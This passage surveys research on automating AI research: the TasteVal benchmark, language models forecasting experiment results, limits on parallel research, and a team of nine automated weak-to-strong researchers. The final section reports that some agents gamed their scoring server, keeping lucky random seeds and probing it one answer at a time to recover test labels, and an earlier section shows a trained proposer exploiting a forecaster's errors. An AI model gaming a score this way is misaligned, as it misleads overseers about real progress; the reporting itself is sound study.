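The trained model still made harmful proposals more often than GPT-6-sol with the records, so its higher average came from larger gains when its proposals worked. The result suggests that a developer can use some experimental compute to improve a model's judgment and then get more from later experiments. However, all the measured gains are on small models, and Lin and colleagues drew the initial experiments from a library of known training techniques.

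### How *TasteVal* measures experimental taste

Experimental taste is skill at designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from their results. In most tests of AI research ability, an agent with good taste can still fail because it writes bad code. P-Zero Research designed *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, to separate taste from coding ability.

The AI system under test acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate Coder, which is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher can follow the run as it happens, cancel it, and plan the next one. It never sees the code, and the Coder is not allowed to give research advice in its reports.

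The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, pretraining and fine-tuning language models, and modeling human preferences. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. The Researcher sees its score on a validation set after each submission, but the final result depends on a hidden test set.

P-Zero Research keeps the tasks secret but has published a similar one. In the published task, the Researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion tokens in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a model with 33.5 million parameters on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on clean text in the nine languages.

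For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions with the same Coder. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The expert baseline for each task is the best human attempt.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

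compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach the same score

The multiplier is the time the expert takes to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model takes to reach it. Suppose the expert finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours, while the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The lower final score is 1.0, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.6 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. *TasteVal* takes the geometric mean of the multipliers across tasks, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 1 on another gives 2 overall.

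This comparison does not count anything a model achieves beyond the expert's final score. For the newest models, *TasteVal* therefore measures the multiplier against Opus 5.0 and converts it into expert units.

### Results against human experts

P-Zero Research tested 20 models, with six attempts per model on each task. This table gives some of the results. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

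| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert per task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
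| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above 1. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The intervals account for variation between tasks and between a model's own attempts, but not for variation in the experts' results. With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline is the best of about three expert attempts on average, so one more strong expert could raise it.

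Among leading models, the compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8), with no clear acceleration.

These trends can both be right, because progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert's score is 0.88 after 17.4 hours and 1.0 after 40, and a model's score is 14% higher than the expert's at every point. The model reaches 1.0 after 17.4 hours, which gives a compute multiplier of 2.3, but after 40 hours its score is still only 14% higher. The compute multiplier is the better measure for a developer who wants a given improvement sooner, but a developer who plans to use the full 40 hours anyway gains much less.

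In the hypothetical 100-day research cycle, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the 40 days of small and medium tests to about 17. If coding also became instant, the cycle would take 67 days, making it 1.48 times as fast. The full-scale run would then take about three quarters of that time.

P-Zero Research also put its trend into two forecasting models. In the AI Futures Model, the chance that better taste alone leads to ever faster doublings of research speed rises from 51% to 88%. In the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, algorithmic progress sustains itself under most of that study's assumptions if AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people. But if people still receive a third of research spending, progress doesn't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30%. P-Zero Research calls these results naive extrapolations, and they depend on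 taste improving as fast in frontier research as on tasks that need one GPU.

### More thinking per experiment

If labor can replace compute, an AI system should need fewer experiments when it thinks longer about each one. *TasteVal* tests this with Opus 5.0, whose multiplier rises from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the highest.

P-Zero Research then stopped the model from idling while an experiment ran by requiring it to generate at least 200,000 tokens of thinking and other output between experiments, unless the current one finished first. On the six tasks used for this comparison, the compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high as at the ordinary highest setting, and the total cost was 53% higher. The model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, listed conditions for stopping a run, and searched the literature more widely. It also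 canceled more experiments.

This is one of the few direct measurements of thought replacing experimental compute. But the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the data are consistent with no benefit. Thinking also uses chips, and *TasteVal* doesn't count that use toward the 40-hour budget. At the benchmark's assumed price of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours of GPU time costs $100, so running AI systems accounts for roughly two-thirds of the cost of an average Opus 5.5 attempt. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to take some away from experiments to do more thinking.

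### Clean scores and familiar ideas

The *TasteVal* tasks are easier than frontier research in an important way, because the Researcher can check its progress at any time with a fast, reliable score. P-Zero Research made versions of four tasks in which the model knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts also had the score when they set the baseline, so the comparison is unfair to the models.

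Leading models still have some weaknesses in judging results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. (Models' ability to predict results, which *TasteVal* tests separately, is also improving.)

To measure originality, P-Zero Research had an AI system sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published components, "modified" ones change the structure of at least one component, and "invented" ones contain a component that doesn't exist in the literature. None of the 540 submissions was invented, nor was any of about 1,600 other experiments from the models' best attempts.

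None of the experts' submissions were invented either (20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified), so this doesn't show that people are more inventive. Forty GPU-hours on a well-defined problem may favor known techniques. But the result means that *TasteVal* provides little evidence about research that depends on new ideas. *TasteVal* also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on.

### Open-ended research questions

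Kirgis and colleagues tested a less structured kind of research. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models, and GPU credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

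Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the original researchers' own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours.

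The agents also handled criticism badly. Their own AI reviewers found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have changed the research design.

Opus 4.8 came close to the best human experts on *TasteVal*, with a multiplier of 0.84, so the contrast suggests that a clear score matters a lot. A clear score lets an agent tell when an approach isn't working. Otherwise, the agent has to decide what would count as an answer and whether a failed test reflects a bad idea or a bad experiment.

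Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways, but Kirgis and colleagues have not yet tested newer models such as Opus 5. They also don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving well-defined scores.

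A shortage of labor did not cause the agents' failures. Both left more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent, even though they could see how much was left and had instructions to use it.

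## Predicting an experiment's result before running it

Automated researchers can propose changes much faster than a developer can test them, so the developer can use forecasts to choose which ones to test. In a single call, a language model reads a description of the training setup, the proposed change and the results of earlier experiments, and estimates how much the change will improve the score. The developer then tests only the changes with the highest estimates.

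### From regression to language models

Researchers were trying this before today's chatbots existed. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) trained a regression model to predict scores on nine language-processing tasks from facts such as the amount of training data and how closely related two languages are. For one translation task, they also asked ten machine-translation researchers to forecast the scores. Given the same past results, the researchers had a typical error of 7.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality, compared with 6.0 for the model. But the model did badly when it had few similar cases to learn from. In a separate Portuguese-to-English test, where scores were high, its typical error was 10 points because its records contained only two other experiments with scores that high.

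Language models can judge a new idea described in words or code, which a regression model can't do because it needs every experiment as a fixed list of features. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had language models pick the better of two research ideas, and other researchers later did the same with pairs of machine-learning programs. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Models pick the better program more often than chance but far from perfectly, and on research ideas the most accurate models are those fine-tuned on past outcomes. A choice between two ideas doesn't show how much better one is, so newer studies have models predict a number.

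### 288 ideas on eight tasks

Bansal and colleagues used eight tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions, including identifying dog breeds, flagging toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. For each task, they started with a program that scored near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. Three AI models each proposed and implemented 12 changes per task, four to the original program and two to each of the four resulting programs, for a total of 288 changes. Half of the prompts asked for a change that looked reasonable but would make the score worse, so that the data would include plenty of unsuccessful changes. After removing failed runs and unusable predictions, the team had 269 changes to analyze.

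The team then gave five models the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact code edit, and had them forecast the score after each change. To make the tasks comparable, the team divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. The main measure is R², the share of the variation that forecasts and results have in common. It is 0 if forecasts and results are unrelated and 1 if plotting them against each other gives a straight line. The slope is how much the average forecast rises when the actual change rises by 1.

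| Forecasting model | R² | √R² | Correct direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% | 0.21 |

Prediction accuracy varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on toxic comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights) as a change that should lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a drop, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

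All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. Some underestimation is reasonable, because an uncertain forecast should stay closer to the average. If forecast effects are plotted against actual effects, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49, which is lower than the slope for Opus 5.5.

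For choosing experiments, it is more useful to know how much improvement to expect from a given forecast, which is R² divided by the slope. When Opus 5.5 forecasts an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement is about 0.8 standard deviations on average. For the other models, it is 0.6 to 0.7. So although the models underestimate the changes that turn out to be large, a developer can expect the changes that look most promising to fall somewhat short of their forecasts.

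### What the best-looking idea is worth

Bansal and colleagues also use R² to estimate the gain from the idea a model ranks highest. If forecasts and results are jointly normal, that idea achieves on average √R² times the best idea's gain, or about 70% of it for Opus 5.5.

Under that assumption, √R² is the correlation between forecasts and results, so an idea whose forecast is z standard deviations above average has an expected result √R² × z standard deviations above average. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With 16 ideas, the highest forecast and the best result are therefore each 1.77 standard deviations above their own average, on average. The idea with the highest forecast has an expected result 0.70 × 1.77 = 1.24 standard deviations above average, which is 70% of the best idea's 1.77. A different number of ideas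 would change both figures but not their ratio.

| What the developer does | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Runs one idea at random | 0 |
| Forecasts 16 ideas and runs the top one | 1.24 |
| Forecasts 100 ideas and runs the top one | 1.76 |
| Runs 16 ideas and keeps the best | 1.77 |

On these assumptions, forecasting the results of 100 ideas and running one is about as good as running 16. This would save a lot of compute for a developer with many ideas and few chips.

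However, these gains are relative to the average idea, not the existing program. If the average idea lowers the score by one standard deviation, the best of 16 ideas improves on the existing program by 0.77 standard deviations and the top-ranked idea by only 0.24. The top-ranked idea's gain is then 31% of the best idea's, instead of 70%.

The bell curve also fits the data only roughly, since most ideas barely changed the score and a few changed it a lot. When most of the value comes from rare large gains, the result depends on whether the model can identify those few ideas. Models sometimes can, as on one task where Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 2.96 for an idea that gained 2.75, though Kimi K3 forecast that the same idea would do harm.

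The deliberately bad proposals may make the forecasts look better than they would in ordinary research. They widen the range of results, and it's easier to tell a good idea from a bad one than to rank ideas that were all meant to help. But the team ran each idea only once, so part of the unexplained variation is training noise that nobody could predict.

### Forecasts that draw on past experiments

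Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much past results improve forecasts. At Amazon, they collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine research environments, each a particular model with its training recipe, data, budget and score. The environments cover pretraining, post-training and making finished models run faster. The experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 chips.

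The researchers put past records into Claude Opus 5's prompt, without training it further, and asked it to predict the gain from changes it hadn't seen. They scored its forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the changes in exactly the right order and 0 if their order is unrelated to the results.

| Environment | Records in the prompt | Rank correlation without records | With records |
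|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a 100-million-parameter model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code, 7 billion parameters | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.506 | 0.774 |

Records from other environments also helped, though less. For each of five small language models, Opus 5 received 244 records, all from the other four. The average rank correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729. It rose for all five models, but for two of them the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

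A simple statistical method that copied the results of the most similar past changes did reasonably well within an environment but failed across environments. For example, it forecast that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve the fifth model, because Muon had usually helped in the other four environments. But that model's recipe already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 forecast the loss almost exactly, even without any records. This kind of knowledge about why a change works is the main advantage of a language model over the regression methods of 2020.

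### Running 3 candidates out of 16

To test whether better forecasts lead to better choices, Wang and colleagues divided the unseen changes into random groups of 16 and let the forecaster pick three from each. They compared the best result among those three with the best result in the group. The table gives the average shortfall in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Environment and source of records | Random choice | Opus 5 without records | Opus 5 with records |
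|---|---|---|---|
| 100-million-parameter model, same environment | 13.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Diffusion language model, same environment | 10.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Average of five small models, other environments | 11.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Most of the improvement over random choice came from what Opus 5 already knew. In the five small models, this general knowledge removed more than three quarters of the shortfall, and the records removed about half of what remained. The remaining shortfalls are small compared with training noise. When the researchers retrained the same model with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 to 5.7 thousandths. A developer who ran all 16 candidates once would therefore often pick a change that scored well by chance over one that was better.

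Forecasting is also much cheaper than running the experiments. Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6.30, while a typical experiment used about $127 of computing. Forecasting all 16 and running three would cost about $387, compared with about $2,030 for running all 16.

The researchers then simulated longer searches on the 100-million-parameter model. Each of the eight rounds added 16 new candidates, and the forecaster chose three to test from all those not yet run, so it tested 24 of 128 in total. All forecasters learned from their own results during the search. Compared with a forecaster that started with no records, one that started with 244 records from the same environment found a best gain 15.8% larger, and one that started with 244 records from other environments found a best gain 11.6% larger.

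These improvements look modest once the 244 initial experiments that produced the records are included. That is about ten times as many experiments as the search itself ran, and the search's budget excludes them. A developer that already has old records gets the benefit with almost no extra work, but collecting them for a single search wouldn't be worthwhile. The averages also come from only five searches on one small model. The candidates came from a fixed pool, so the searches couldn't use what they learned to propose better ideas.

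Records of past experiments improved predictions much more than extra reasoning did. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased the rank correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while giving it records at the lowest setting increased the correlation to 0.892. Thirteen language models showed the same pattern, and the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Bansal and colleagues found a larger benefit from reasoning, which raised R² for Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49, but their forecasters had no past experiments to consult. Even with unlimited research labor to do the reasoning, real experiments would still be needed to produce the records.

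This gives automated researchers a reason to organize their work differently. People often don't write up failed experiments, but an automated system could log every run, including failures, in a standard form. Each experiment would then improve later forecasts as well as answer its own question.

### How much of a result anyone could predict

*TasteVal* tested how well models choose experiments and how well they forecast results. In the forecasting test, models received the task, a description of an experiment, and the results of earlier experiments in the same run, and predicted the experiment's score. The test covered 1,173 experiments from 120 research runs on four tasks. It divided each prediction error by the average change between successive scores earlier in that run.

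A naive forecast that the score won't change from the last experiment has an average error of 0.608. A forecaster that knew the average result of every experiment would still have an error of about 0.211, because identical experiments give different scores. *TasteVal* estimates this limit by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each. Current models have an error of about 0.41, which closes about half of the gap between the naive forecast and the limit. Predicting the run's best score so far is a slightly better naive forecast, with an error of 0.561, and the models have closed about 43% of the gap between that error and the limit.

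The true limit may be higher than 0.211, because the estimate doesn't account for two programmers implementing the same description differently. The models could then be closer to the limit than they appear.

The error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, although the fitted curve assumes that they eventually reach the limit. The models' skill at choosing experiments has recently improved much faster, so better forecasts of scores are probably not the main reason for that improvement.

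### Predicting a program's output

Ko, Wang and colleagues (*MLE-World*, 2026) fine-tuned a model specifically for forecasting instead of putting records into a prompt. The model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on logs of about 500,000 program runs from 17 MLE-bench tasks. It reads a program and predicts everything the program will print, including error messages, training logs and the final score. On 1,700 new programs, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models without this training.

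The programs were new, but they were written for tasks used in training. On three tasks left out of training, accuracy fell to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the better of the larger models. Many of the predictions also concern bugs. More than half of the programs in the training data crashed, and spotting a syntax error takes less insight than judging a research idea. When the program did produce a score, the forecast was within 5% of it in 78.1% of cases, compared with 55.6% for copying the score of the most similar past program.

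Ko and colleagues then let a research agent skip real runs when the forecaster's confidence was high. This cut the time spent running programs by 30 to 40% with no clear loss in the quality of the final solutions. But the agent still ran every program that the forecaster predicted would beat the best so far, and it used only real scores to choose which solution to submit.

### Forecasts go stale

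A forecaster becomes less reliable when another system learns to exploit its mistakes. Lin and colleagues found this when they used forecasts as the reward for training a model to propose better training recipes. Early in training, the forecaster correctly identified the better of two proposals 72% of the time. With the same 100 records throughout, its accuracy had fallen to 37% by the end, below the 50% expected from guessing.

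Accuracy can be worse than guessing because training favors whatever the forecaster rates highly, including changes it rates highly by mistake. In one case, the forecaster predicted that an optimizer change would help a small model called NanoChat, but the change made it worse. The share of NanoChat proposals using the change rose from 30% to 79%. Nobody had tested the change, so there was no result to correct the forecaster's error.

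When the team added results from its regular test runs to the forecaster's records, accuracy stayed at 61%, and the share of proposals with the NanoChat mistake fell to 8% after the first update. Testing the highest-rated proposals worked much better than testing random ones, because it exposed the errors that training was about to reinforce.

The earlier calculation, in which forecasting 100 ideas was as good as running 16, may overstate the value of forecasting. As a developer searches through more proposals, more of the top-ranked ones will be ones the forecaster overrated. If the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, the top-ranked idea still keeps improving as the search grows. But if the forecaster greatly overrates a few unusual ideas, a large search will find them and rank them at the top.

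### From small experiments to frontier research

The largest model in any of these studies has 7 billion parameters, and most have a few hundred million or fewer. Opus 5 had a rank correlation of 0.62 on the 7-billion-parameter model, the lowest of the five environments. Opus 5 also had the fewest records in that environment, so model size may not be the reason. But large models will always have fewer records because each experiment takes more compute, such as the roughly 400 GPU-hours per experiment on this model.

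The tests of transfer between environments don't show whether forecasts carry over to much larger models, because the five language models involved differ in size by less than a factor of two. None of the studies asked a forecaster with records from small models to predict results for much larger ones. A change that looks useless on small models but helps large ones would be particularly hard to predict, because the records would suggest that it doesn't help. Scaling laws can correct for size, but somebody must first run experiments with the recipe at several sizes.

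The changes in these studies, including those in *TasteVal*, are also mostly familiar. Language models' training data includes a great deal about learning rates, optimizers and regularization, but nothing about the results of an idea that nobody has tried. Accuracy drops on new tasks in *MLE-World*, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters, though those tasks involve new datasets rather than new ideas.

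Relying on forecasts could therefore make research more conservative. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, models designed ideas to make the score worse, but 15 to 27% of those ideas improved it. A developer who ran only ideas with high forecasts would miss most of the ideas that helped. One remedy is to give some priority to candidates whose results are uncertain. Ko and colleagues tried this, and the agent's average leaderboard position rose from the 39th to the 45th percentile in one small comparison. This approach uses more compute on experiments that are likely to fail, but the forecaster would learn the most from them.

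### Ranking experiments or replacing them

For now, developers mainly use forecasts to rank experiments. They can drop an idea without testing it if the forecast is that it won't help, because a mistake means missing only one improvement. Adding a change to the model without testing it is much riskier. Opus 5.5 got the direction wrong for 18% of ideas. At that rate, a recipe with 20 untested changes would probably contain three or four harmful ones, and the developer wouldn't know which.

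Good ranking could still be very valuable when compute is scarce, because in the economic model it raises the maximum pace of progress. The strongest evidence is for small experiments on familiar kinds of changes, where a developer has many old records and can keep adding new ones. If forecasts replaced five of the ten rounds of small tests, the hypothetical 100-day research cycle would take 90 days, with 70 still spent on the medium-size tests and the full-scale run.

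## Running experiments in parallel and the critical path

A developer still has to run its best experiments, however well it ranks them. Running several in parallel produces results sooner, and automated researchers could plan and monitor far more experiments at once than people can. How much time this saves depends on how many experiments must wait for earlier results.

### Work and depth

Computer scientists describe a parallel job with two numbers. Its work is the total machine time that all its steps need. Its depth is the length of its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. With p machines, the job takes at least the larger of two times:

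time ≥ max(work ÷ p, depth)

Suppose a researcher wants to test ten unrelated changes to a model, and each test takes one machine two days. (A machine here means as much hardware as one run can use efficiently.) The work is 20 machine-days and the depth is two days. One machine finishes in 20 days, five machines in four days and ten machines in two, but an eleventh saves no more time. If each test instead depends on the result of the one before, the depth is 20 days and extra machines don't help.

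*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a main agent trained to hand parts of a research question to several subagents at once. The main agent waits for all their reports, so the slowest subagent determines the length of the wait. If three subagents take 5, 8 and 20 steps, the main agent waits 20 steps.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to science as a whole. If 90% of scientific labor is routine and the other 10% is a chain of insights that each build on the last, speeding up the routine part can make science at most 10 times as fast. But this limit assumes that each insight takes as long as it does today. If AI systems reached each insight five times as fast, the limit would rise to 50 times, though in AI research they would still have to wait for experimental results.

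### Searching for a threshold

The hypothetical 100-day research cycle includes 20 days of small tests, in ten rounds of two days. Suppose the tests search a list of 1,000 learning rates, in increasing order, for the highest one at which a new design trains without diverging. With one run per round, the researcher tests the middle learning rate, discards half of the list, and repeats with the remaining half. Ten rounds are enough because 2^10 is 1,024.

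With nine runs per round, the researcher tests nine evenly spaced settings, which divide the list into ten parts. The first round reduces 1,000 possibilities to 100, the second leaves 10 and the third leaves one. In general, each round of k runs reduces the number of possibilities by a factor of k + 1.

| Runs per round | Rounds | Total runs | Days with a machine for each run | Days with one machine |
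|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 6 | 54 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 4 | 124 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 2 | 1,998 |

With nine machines, testing takes 6 days instead of 20, and the whole cycle takes 86 days. But the search needs 27 runs instead of ten, because the researcher has to choose all nine settings in a round before seeing any of that round's results. If the cluster's size is fixed and a single run could use all of it efficiently, the 27 runs take 54 days and the cycle grows to 134 days.

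Parallel searching therefore saves time by using more compute, so it doesn't help when compute is the scarce input. A small run often can't fill a whole cluster, so a developer may be able to run nine side by side, but the other eight take up chips that other projects could have used. A company with many questions and a fixed stock of chips would answer 2.7 times as many if each project searched one run at a time instead of nine and the projects shared the cluster. Unrelated tests can run in parallel without extra compute, since ten of them need ten runs either way.

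Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, developed a mathematical model for the US Air Force. It built on research at the RAND Corporation, which had found that parallel projects are most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. Similarly, an AI developer can often afford 27 runs of a small proxy model, but not 27 full-scale runs.

Forecasts can reduce the waste. Suppose each experiment's design depends only on whether the previous change helped or hurt. Opus 5.5 predicted this correctly for 82% of changes in the tests by Bansal and colleagues. A developer could run an experiment and its most likely follow-up at the same time, and run a different follow-up only if the forecast was wrong. At that accuracy, ten dependent experiments run in pairs would take about 12 days on average instead of 20, and use 10.9 runs instead of ten. This wouldn't help much with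 the threshold search, because its tests are chosen to have results that are hard to predict.

### Trammell's limit on useful research effort

Most economic models of AI research allow for some duplicated work but put no limit on how many researchers can be useful at once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the standard equation, which has the same form as Whitfill and Wu's:

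rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ again accounts for the efficiency lost by working in parallel, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At λ = 0.5, every doubling of research effort speeds up progress by 41%, whether the number of researchers grows from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million. Multiplying effort by a trillion would speed up progress by a factor of a million.

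Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He argues, for example, that no number of engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples would include a simulator accurate enough to test many factory layouts at once and software for coordinating a team of AI agents.

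Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that parallelization technology can absorb. In the standard equation, R becomes min(R, P), where P is the capacity for parallel work. If λ is 0.5 and today's tools can absorb 10,000 times the current effort, progress can't exceed 100 times today's pace until the tools improve.

Trammell's limit would apply even to a company with unlimited chips, whereas the ceiling in the economic model of compute and labor comes from a shortage of chips. He gives two reasons for the limit in AI research: experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's plans and learn from each other's results.

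Trammell describes three cases for what happens after automation, depending on how fast parallelization technology improves. If that technology keeps up with the growth in research effort, the standard prediction holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than AI technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

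A hypothetical example shows how much the cases differ. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. Each doubling lets the same chips run three times as many automated researchers, but the next doubling takes twice as much research. For simplicity, λ is 1, and the tools can initially absorb exactly the effort available.

| Growth in parallel capacity with each doubling | Result | Second doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes |
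|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times or more | standard explosion | 8 months | 2.4 months |
| 2.5 times | slower explosion | 9.6 months | 4.9 months |
| 2 times | steady growth | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 times | slowing growth | 16 months | 38 months |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* bases its case for an explosion on evidence that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Trammell accepts that such evidence is informative, because his model would also rule out an explosion if software had improved more slowly than effort had grown. But he thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them. If he is right, we can learn little from the historical record about where the limit on parallel work lies.

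Even a mild limit on parallelization could affect whether AI progress keeps accelerating. Tadepalli estimates that when cumulative research effort doubles, the effective supply of AI research labor on fixed chips grows by 1.07 doublings, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress can keep accelerating only if this number is above 1. If parallelization technology allowed useful labor to grow by only nine tenths as many doublings, the central estimate would fall to 0.96, which is below 1. The interval is wide, however, and the limit would change whether progress can keep accelerating in only part of it.

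The standard equation could also be too pessimistic. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell pointed out that much of the difficulty in dividing up research comes from human brains communicating slowly. A company can't merge four employees into one mind, but it might be able to build a neural network four times as large. If so, a fixed penalty for parallel work estimated from human research would overstate how much effort automated researchers waste.

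### Anthropic's nine parallel researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested a team of automated researchers on a real research problem. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only available supervision comes from a weaker one, which is similar to people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

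gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, and a student trained by the new method scores 75%, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked at the same time, each in an isolated computing environment. They chose their own experiments, posted findings to a shared forum, and uploaded their code for others to use. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked.

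Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 for computing and model use. The comparison is uneven because the agents worked for longer in total and could invent new methods. They could also score their results as often as they liked, which let them overfit. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the model that scored best by chance, and some worked out the correct labels of individual test examples by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

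Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but the critical path makes this doubtful. Each training run in their experiment took up to two hours. The nine agents worked an average of 89 hours each, enough for about 44 two-hour runs in sequence. A six-hour project would have time for only three such runs in sequence, however many agents took part. Thousands of agents could try thousands of ideas in each round, but they would have few chances to build on the results.

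The experiment also shows how much effort parallel researchers can duplicate. Wen and colleagues compared two teams, one where each agent started with its own broad research direction and one with no assigned directions. To measure variety, they had Claude sort the agents' ideas into 11 families, then calculated the entropy of the distribution, which is higher when ideas are spread more evenly across more families. If nine agents each work on a different family, the entropy is 3.2 bits. If six work on one family and three on another, it is 0.9 bits.

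Agents with assigned directions stayed more varied, improved faster and reached a higher final score than agents without them, which soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as training a model on its own predictions. The comparison used only one team of each kind, but it suggests that a short instruction can prevent a lot of duplication. More detailed planning was worse in earlier tests. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, these also clustered in a few families, and many that sounded sensible didn't work.

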